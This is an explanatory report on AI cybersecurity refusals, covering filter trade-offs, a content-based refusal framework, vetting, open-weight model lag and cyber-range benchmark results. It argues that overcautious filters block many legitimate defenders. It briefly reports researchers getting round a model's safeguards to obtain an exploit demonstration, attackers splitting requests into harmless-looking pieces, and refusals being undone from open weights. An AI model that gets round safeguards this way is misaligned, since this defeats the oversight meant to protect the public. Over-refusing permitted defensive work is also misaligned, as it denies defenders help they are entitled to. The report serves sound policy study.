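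Defenders can't simply avoid the requests that look most malicious, such as asking a model to reproduce a flaw. Researchers can hardly ever confirm that a flaw is dangerous unless they try to reproduce it, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, cited in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. An attacker might be unable to reach the flaw in practice, or it might depend on a rare configuration.

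Defenders also handle attackers' material. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A defender who uploads an intruder's commands for analysis is therefore submitting the kind of text the filters are designed to detect.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means deliberately setting filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

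If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will come from legitimate users. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers send 100 of every 100,000 security requests, and that a filter blocks 99% of their requests and 5% of everyone else's. It blocks 99 requests from attackers and 4,995 from legitimate users, or about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That may be justified if a single attack would do enough harm, but it is much harder to justify if the attacker can get the same help from another model.

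In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It described the task as routine defensive work, but trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, which limits the loss, but legitimate users still lost some of Fable 5's help with work that an attacker could have done with any of the other eight models.

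### Judging the content of a request

If intent is hard to read, a developer could judge a request by what the model would do to fulfil it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose a way to do this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They wrote two introductions for the same request, which was to collect files that might contain passwords and then delete the records of the search. Three frontier models refused one version and accepted the other.

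Their framework rates requests on five properties. Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack the model would carry out, and offensive risk is the harm the attack could do. Technical complexity is the expertise the response would supply. Defensive benefit is how much the response could improve someone's security, and expected frequency is how often legitimate users ask for that kind of help.

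A developer then weighs the danger of a response against its benefit. The danger depends on how much the response would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much harm would follow. The complexity rating matters because a simple answer that anyone could look up adds little to an attacker's chances. The benefit depends on how useful the response is and how many defenders need it. Linder and colleagues assess danger one response at a time because a few attacks cause most of the harm, while defensive benefits build up across many users.

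The table shows how three simple policies might treat a request to check a program's code for common security flaws. The verdicts are illustrative, since under the framework each developer decides how much risk to accept.

| Request and stated purpose | By topic | By stated intent | By content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the code; the user claims to own it | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Check the code; the user admits planning a break-in | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
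| Check the code and write an exploit; the user claims to own it | Refuse | Allow | Refuse, or require vetting |

A topic ban blocks all three requests because they all concern security flaws. A policy based on stated intent allows them for anyone who claims an acceptable purpose. Under the content-based policy, the decision changes only when the user asks for an exploit. Linder and colleagues rate the check as a minimal contribution to an attack, because the attacker would still have to do most of the work. They rate the version that adds an exploit as a meaningful contribution.

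The second row looks odd because the model would help somebody who has just admitted to planning a crime. A developer can avoid this by having the model ignore innocent explanations but refuse when a user states a criminal purpose, since few legitimate users would claim to be criminals. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from vetted users.

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the research, notes that the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the work. It also gives two main limitations. Experts have to rate the requests by hand, so a developer would need to train software to do it at scale. The framework also treats each request separately, and attackers can split their work into pieces that look harmless. Irregular cites a real campaign, GTG-1002, in which attackers did this.

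The exploit in the third row is also hard to handle with a content-based policy, because a maintainer may need it to test a patch and an attacker may want the same one for a break-in. Only knowledge of the user can separate the two requests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, published in July 2026, put exploit work in a category called "high risk dual use", which Anthropic blocked by default but would unblock for vetted defenders. Work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, was in a separate category, and defenders could not apply for access to it through the same programme.

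### Offensive overhang

Restrictions can create an offensive overhang, in which attackers are ahead of most defenders. This happens when attackers get a comparable model from elsewhere while the developer keeps refusing to do the same work for anyone it has not vetted.

Suppose a commercial model can perform some task in January but refuses to do it for the public, and an open-weight model can perform the same task from July. The refusals may delay attackers for six months. If the developer keeps them in place until the following January, attackers can use the open-weight model for the second six months, while defenders who rely on the commercial model still get no help with the task. Refusals that were useful at first therefore mainly burden defenders after July, even though the commercial model has not changed.

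Defenders can in principle close the gap by downloading the same open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. Talos points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business. Other organisations might wait months for the hardware and struggle to find people who can run it. Campbell and colleagues also expect that employers' rules will restrict many defenders to commercial models. They worry more about automated defence, because a person can reword a refused request, but an AI agent might fail without alerting anyone and leave a system exposed.

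### Vetting, deterrence and monitoring

Supporters of refusals can reply that developers relax the restrictions for professional defenders they have checked. Vetting also avoids the problem with authorisation claims in the competition study, because nobody has to trust a claim made in a request. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a researcher who ran into Anthropic's safeguards, applied for verification and got approval a few days later.

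A wait of a few days can be too long during an attack. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal systems over one weekend. Anthropic's target for reviewing penetration testers is two weeks, and in late 2026 heavy demand was delaying those reviews. A team that applies only after meeting a refusal during an incident will probably not be reviewed in time.

The rules also favour established organisations. Independent researchers can't get the access level that covers exploit development. A small testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Work for clients needs separate approval. InternetUA reports that even verified users complain of getting a full answer one day and a refusal the next for the same request.

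Other people never apply because security is only a small part of their job. The techtipsy engineer objected to handing over an identity document, accepting data retention and waiting for a decision, with no guarantee of approval, just to protect a product they already controlled. Anthropic lets some organisations with an existing exemption avoid data retention, but this does little for people without one.

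A second defence of refusals is that they can be useful without stopping experts. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that professionals usually absorb a code of ethics during their long training, whereas AI can give dangerous abilities to people who never had that training. A refusal may make such people give up, and Anthropic argues that its filters are costly and difficult to get round.

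Nobody has shown how many novice attackers give up after a refusal and how many switch to another model. Companies now rent out computing power that customers can use to run unrestricted models, so an attacker may not need the skill to set up the hardware. Refusals also affect unskilled defenders. A small business with no security specialist is the least able to do the work by hand, so it has the most to gain from a model's help. Its staff may not know that another model would have answered.

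Developers can also catch misuse that refusals miss. By monitoring an account over time, they can spot an attack that has been split into harmless-looking requests, and ban the user. But bans don't necessarily end the activity. Talos reports that state-sponsored groups banned from commercial services moved their research to models they run themselves. The groups lost access to the best commercial models, but the developers could no longer monitor them.

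Better monitoring could eventually let developers refuse less, because they would have another way to stop abusive users. Anthropic says it is starting to consider "account trust signals" in its filters. Established customers might then get fewer refusals without a formal application, but a new researcher would have no track record.

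## The case that the advantage erodes as capable models spread

A developer's refusals and identity checks apply only to its own model. People who expect the defenders' advantage to erode point out that an attacker can use any model that can do the same work as Claude Mythos. The advantage lasts until attackers get such a model, and Mythos's developer has little control over most of the ways they could get one.

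Commey (2026) models this argument mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Attackers might develop a substitute themselves, steal the original, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or use a release from a rival or foreign developer. The substitute only has to be adequate for the task. For example, a model might replace Mythos for finding flaws even if it can't break into a network by itself.

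Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month and that the routes are independent. The average wait for the first success is then

average wait = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

where each r is the average number of times per year that a route would succeed. Suppose an attacker has three routes, each of which would take three years on average. Each rate is 1/3, so the attacker waits only one year on average for whichever comes first. If a developer closes one route completely, the average wait rises to 18 months. The restriction gains six months, although the route it closed would have taken three years by itself. Real routes are not independent, since a rival's new model also gives other developers something to copy.

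Restricting a model also delays defenders to whom the developer has not given access. Commey's baseline figures, which are assumed rather than measured, have well-resourced attackers waiting an average of just over a year for a substitute and ordinary defenders waiting nearly a year and a half. After one year, the attacker would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defender 50%. Critics of refusals fear this offensive overhang. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish their models, because publication would also help unskilled attackers and could not be reversed. In Commey's model, each of the four release policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions.

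### Another developer reaches the same level

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

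According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish the simulated attack. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite the results that AISI published for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

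| AISI report | Model | Expert-level challenges | Simulated attack finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 73% | 3 of 10 attempts |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 attempts |

In the 30 April comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the expert challenges, slightly below GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank two models with confidence, even when one finishes six times and the other three. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

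The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and the same is true of GPT-5.5.

OpenAI caught up faster than some observers expected. In April *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentioned reports that OpenAI was about six months from a comparable model. AISI published its GPT-5.5 results 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026) stressed in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The public version had safeguards, so OpenAI's progress did not give attackers the full capability. But keeping it from them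 now depended on two companies' safeguards, and an attacker has to defeat only the weaker set.

Other developers are likely to build models with similar cyber skills, even if they have no interest in cyberattacks. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general ability to write and reason about code. After testing GPT-5.5, AISI suggested that attack skills may be a by-product of broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Every leading developer wants those abilities for commercial reasons.

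Progress was also accelerating. AISI rates cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI warns that it has few long tasks and that the trend is not a forecast.

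Faster progress shortens the time before a rival reaches any fixed level, such as Mythos Preview's in April. It also widens the ability gap between the leader and a rival a given number of months behind. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a developer six months behind can handle tasks about 59% as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure is about 41%. Defenders with the newest model may therefore have a larger advantage in skill, but the older capabilities they worried about reach attackers sooner.

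### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The claim that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview is based on comparisons with two different versions of Mythos Preview, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. Some of the first tests used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Project Glasswing's members received was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference.

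Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single index. On this index, the version Anthropic released in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's closest rival, was two to three months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's lead was therefore substantial, equal to four or five months of progress at the usual rate.

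If other developers only kept to the trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027. A defender planning around a seven-month lead could therefore have had less than half that time, or almost twice as much.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. The best models had already nearly mastered every good test of that skill, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may have come partly from funding, since Anthropic's credits helped pay for the searches. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as extensively.

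Evidence from individual programs is also mixed. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI code scanners. Mythos Preview found only one more low-severity flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it searched better than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that AISLE had told the models which code to read and what kind of flaw to look for.

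The security vendor Semgrep gave other models less help. It reports in *Needles and haystacks* that none found the test flaw in a wider search, and none found it reliably even when shown only the function that contained it. They found it reliably only when given a precise description of the flaw, which a real searcher would not have. A model that recognises a known flaw may still be of little use for searching a million lines of code, because nobody knows how many harmless passages it would also report.

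Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Those improvements are valuable to defenders who receive more reports than their staff can review. Restricting Mythos Preview probably denied attackers more help with building exploits than with finding flaws, since public models could already do much of the searching.

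### Open-weight models, copying and theft

If a rival developer's closed model reaches the same level, that developer can still block requests and ban users. Once an open-weight model does, attackers can run it without those controls. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges.

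Distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, can help such developers catch up. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

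Anthropic competes with these companies, but the American government later made the same complaint. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published an advisory on Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models. The agencies named six companies and wrote that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times. They also wrote that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 and had copied skills, including software engineering, from American models.

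Fable 5 blocks many cyber requests, so a rival training a model on its outputs would get relatively little direct information about attacks. But if attack skills grow out of coding skills, training on ordinary programming help may be enough to bring the rival's model closer to having them. Keeping a model private limits this kind of copying, because a few hundred vetted organisations produce far fewer outputs for a rival to collect than a public service does. Anthropic gave up some of that protection when it released a public model with the same underlying abilities.

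Attackers could also steal a model's parameters, which the developer could not recall, just as it cannot recall those of an open-weight model. If someone gains unauthorised access to a model that stays on the developer's servers, the developer can end that access once it discovers it. In April Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an outside group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The group's reported access began as soon as the lead did, so a developer may have little time to correct mistakes in its own restrictions.

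### A weaker model with a better scaffold

The right scaffold can also help a weaker model achieve more, so attackers may not need a new model. Riegler and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research centre Simula, tested this on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws. Their model had 1.2 billion parameters and was small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

The researchers ran the model twice on the same program. In the first run, the model worked inside a full system with hand-built components. In the second, they removed those components and counted only what the model achieved itself.

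| Set-up | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|
| With the expert-built components | 9 of 9 |
| Model alone, counting flaws it showed were real by crashing the program | 0 of 9 |
| Model alone, counting flawed lines it pointed out | 2 of 9 |

The full system finished in about four minutes, but conventional security tools did nearly all the work. Another component had already found the one flaw that the researchers credited to the model. Attributing the full system's score to the model would therefore greatly overestimate the model, though testing it alone would underestimate what an expert could do with it.

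Riegler and colleagues present this as a case study. They had improved the system over five versions against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. They also did not test larger models, so they cannot say whether a better model would make the scaffold unnecessary. The important result is the gap between the two runs, which used the same model on the same program.

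They also cite a larger experiment, AgentFlow, that is closer to the conditions attackers would face. Its researchers used software to search for better scaffolds for an open-weight model. The project found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. It needed 192 graphics processors for seven days, which would put it beyond a casual attacker but not a well-funded one. In separate comparisons using a single frontier model, success rates on 89 computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

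These results also make developers' tests a less reliable guide to what to restrict. A test shows what the model did with that developer's scaffold, and somebody else may get more out of it. Riegler and colleagues accept that this uncertainty is a good reason to restrict a model. They call restriction necessary but insufficient, because attackers can still improve the systems around models they already have.

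### What novices can do with public models

An attacker who cannot build a scaffold can use a commercial one. In an earlier study, RAND, an American research organisation, gave people up to eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges with the help of AI chatbots released by August 2025. The participants ranged from novices to people with some security training. The chatbots produced no statistically significant improvement, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

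Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tried the same challenges again with the programming agent Claude Code. They used two public models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, and gave instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity. The agent solved all the challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

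The researchers conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. They did not recruit a second group of novices, so this conclusion depends on their judgement that the instructions were simple enough for a novice. Both the models and the software around them had changed since the earlier study, so it is impossible to say which contributed more. Even so, by the time Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, products on public sale could supply much of the skill that novices had lacked in 2025.

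The challenges used known kinds of weakness on systems that nobody was actively defending. The researchers expect unpatched systems to be affected first. Unskilled attackers could previously attack these only with programs written by someone else. The researchers also caution that testing only attack skills does not measure any benefit defenders get from the same models. A company could use Claude Code to find and fix its weaknesses before a novice used it to attack them, so RAND's results show that attacks have become easier, but not that the overall balance between attack and defence has changed. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

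### What a temporary lead is worth

Supporters of early access also expect the capability to spread. IAPS wrote that it would not stay exclusive to Anthropic or the United States. But supporters argue that a temporary lead is worth having if defenders use it to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit later.

Riegler and colleagues agree that restrictions give defenders time "on specific exploit chains against specific products", but think that restrictions do much less to hold back the general capability, which several developers already have. A supporter of restrictions could answer that defenders need to protect specific products, and that a flaw patched before attackers get the model stays closed on updated machines afterwards.

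Supporters can also argue that most attackers are not experts. Commey's model treats opportunistic attackers separately for this reason. These attackers have few substitutes, so they would gain almost all the capability of a published AI model, while a well-resourced attacker might soon have had something similar anyway. Riegler's small model also found almost nothing without expert help.

Riegler and colleagues reply that policy on AI-assisted attacks mainly concerns states and organised criminals, who can build good scaffolds themselves. Once somebody publishes a scaffold, less skilled attackers can use it too. The RAND result suggests this can happen quickly. Restriction probably holds back unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, but only until a capable public or open-weight model comes with easy-to-use software.

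The sides differ mainly on how long the lead lasts and what defenders do with it. Commey's assumptions give a simple way to combine the two. Suppose the developer sets no date for a public release. If attackers wait a months on average for a substitute, and selected defenders take d months on average to put protection in place, then the chance that a defender finishes first is

chance = a / (a + d)

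The figures below are invented.

| Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average time | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 67% |
| 12 months | 18 months | 40% |

When attackers' average wait falls from twelve months to six, defenders can keep the same odds by working twice as fast. The formula somewhat overstates defenders' odds, because Commey's model leaves out faulty fixes and leaks from the organisations with early access. A scheduled public release would lower the odds further, since defenders would also have to finish before that date.

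The developer can try to renew defenders' lead by giving them each new generation of models first. By December the most capable models were well ahead of Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, had never solved it.

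A newer model helps defenders only if they act on what it finds. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, concludes that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome depends on the relative capabilities of the two sides. But a water company that has not fixed an old flaw remains exposed to anyone with a model as good as Mythos Preview was in April, no matter how much better the defenders' newest model is.

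## How far freely available models trail the restricted ones

A developer's restrictions can hold back attackers in general only until a comparable open-weight model appears. Researchers therefore measure how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Most estimates for cyber tasks in 2026 fall between four and seven months.

### How researchers measure the lag

Evaluators measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by giving it the same tests they gave earlier closed models. They find the closed model with the most similar score and count the months between the two releases. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, in June 2026. On one set of tests it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so it trailed by four months on those tests.

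Release dates can be ambiguous. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered its new model through its own services in October 2026 but planned to publish the parameters by 4 November. Attackers could run the model on their own machines only once the parameters were published. Closed models can also change after release, as Mythos Preview did, and AISI noted that such updates can change its estimate of what the best models can do.

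The answer also depends on the kind of test. A narrow task checks one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. A cyber range requires a long series of steps, so small differences in reliability add up. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. They would look almost the same on single tasks. In a 32-step attack where any mistake ended the attempt, their chances of finishing would be

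0.99³² ≈ 72% and 0.97³² ≈ 38%

Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller. A model can still appear further behind on a cyber range than on narrow tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses a composite index, which combines many tests into one score. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's counterpart to AISI. On the index's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. An index can compare models that took different tests, but the choice of tests affects the result. If most of the tests involve building exploits, and open-weight models are weakest at that, their lag will look longer.

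Developers' own comparisons can make the lag look shorter. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

### Four to seven months in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI tested the models on 70 narrow tasks. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, and the hardest 8 required at least ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

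| Open-weight model | Closest match on the 70 tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. In its earlier internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months from a study with 291 tasks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

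AISI's four-month figure is better supported than its seven-month figure. The closest matches on narrow tasks stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and let the models work 20 times as long on each. The seven-month figure comes mainly from one range, although AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to plan for so long. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suggests that open-weight models can look strong on individual tests but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but his explanation fits the longer lag on The Last Ones.

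The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Extra attempts only help if the model fails by chance rather than always getting stuck at the same step.

When an open-weight model already does a task reliably, its lag behind restricted models no longer protects anyone from attackers using it for that task, and they save money by doing so. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

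Both open-weight models matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

### Kimi K3 and the gap in building exploits

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters later that month. AISI and CAISI tested it together. Their main test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

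*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports overall ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The other figures in the table come from UK AISI and CAISI.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
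| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

These figures compare Kimi K3 with the best models of the time, so they measure a gap in skill rather than a lag in months. The range result can be used to estimate the lag roughly. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's April report, and Kimi K3 came out about five months after Opus 4.6, so its lag was within AISI's July estimate. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which no model before Mythos Preview had done. In building exploits, however, Kimi K3 was much closer to GLM-5.2 than to the leading models.

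Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The evaluators tested the American models with their filters switched off to measure their full ability, but ordinary users face those filters. For some tasks, an attacker without special access might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refused.

The two institutes called their results preliminary. They ran only a few tests, and Kimi K3's place on CAISI's index depended on ExploitBench alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers a wider range of work. Kimi K3 did well on narrow technical tasks and was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. It did not complete any of the open-ended research on real targets.

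At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on those multi-stage scenarios. Closed models solved their first ones in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first only months later. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability over long tasks.

### Epoch AI's estimate for October

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

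| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | – | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | – | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scored between the leading closed models of March and April, which were six to seven months old when Mantell and Stewart wrote in October. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

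This estimate does not necessarily mean the lag grew after July. Most of the tests in the index measure exploit building, where Kimi K3 had also been furthest behind. Mantell and Stewart also count back from October instead of from GLM-5.3's release. A lag counted that way grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model appears.

Open-weight models seem closer to the leaders in general ability. On Epoch AI's general index, they trailed by an average of four months in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the same matching method and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, compared with 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. An estimate for the best open-weight model is therefore a poor guide to the rest. Mantell and Stewart could not include Kimi K3.1 Pro because it came out on the day they published their figures.

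### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removed training data

Before publishing its new model, Moonshot tried to make it less useful to attackers by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training, a method called data filtering. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the change amid growing fears that AI would make hacking much easier.

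Data filtering is appealing for an open-weight model because it can keep the model from learning a skill at all. Refusal training leaves the skill in place, and anyone who has the parameters can often undo the refusals. But filtering can't distinguish between users, so defenders lose the skill too. Someone with enough data and computing power may also be able to teach the model what its developer left out.

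*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of an in-house test in which Moonshot measured the effect of the reported cut on the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

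Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. It succeeded on this test, because DeepSeek had already released a model that scored higher. But filtering lowered the new model's score by only 9.5 percentage points. Without it, the model would have gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

The small effect is not surprising. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 extensive further training in hundreds of fields, including programming, so the new model presumably kept much of what Kimi K3 had learned about attacks. If attack skills also come from general coding skills, as AISI suspects, removing material about hacking would not remove everything that makes a model good at it.

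AISI then independently tested the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Its report of 8 December 2026 concluded that the two performed comparably, which made Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the detailed results for the two ranges that at least one of the models finished.

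| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: the model starts inside a small company's network | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; reached step 20 of 23 on average | Finished 2 of 10 attempts; reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: the model starts outside, without a password | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Never finished; reached step 21 of 23 at best |

Every machine in the Doing Life range had antivirus software, and the network followed basic security guidance. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Neither model finished the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts.

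Ten attempts are again too few to rank the two models. A model that finishes a range 20% of the time would finish three or more of ten attempts about a third of the time. The results do not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 could be modestly better.

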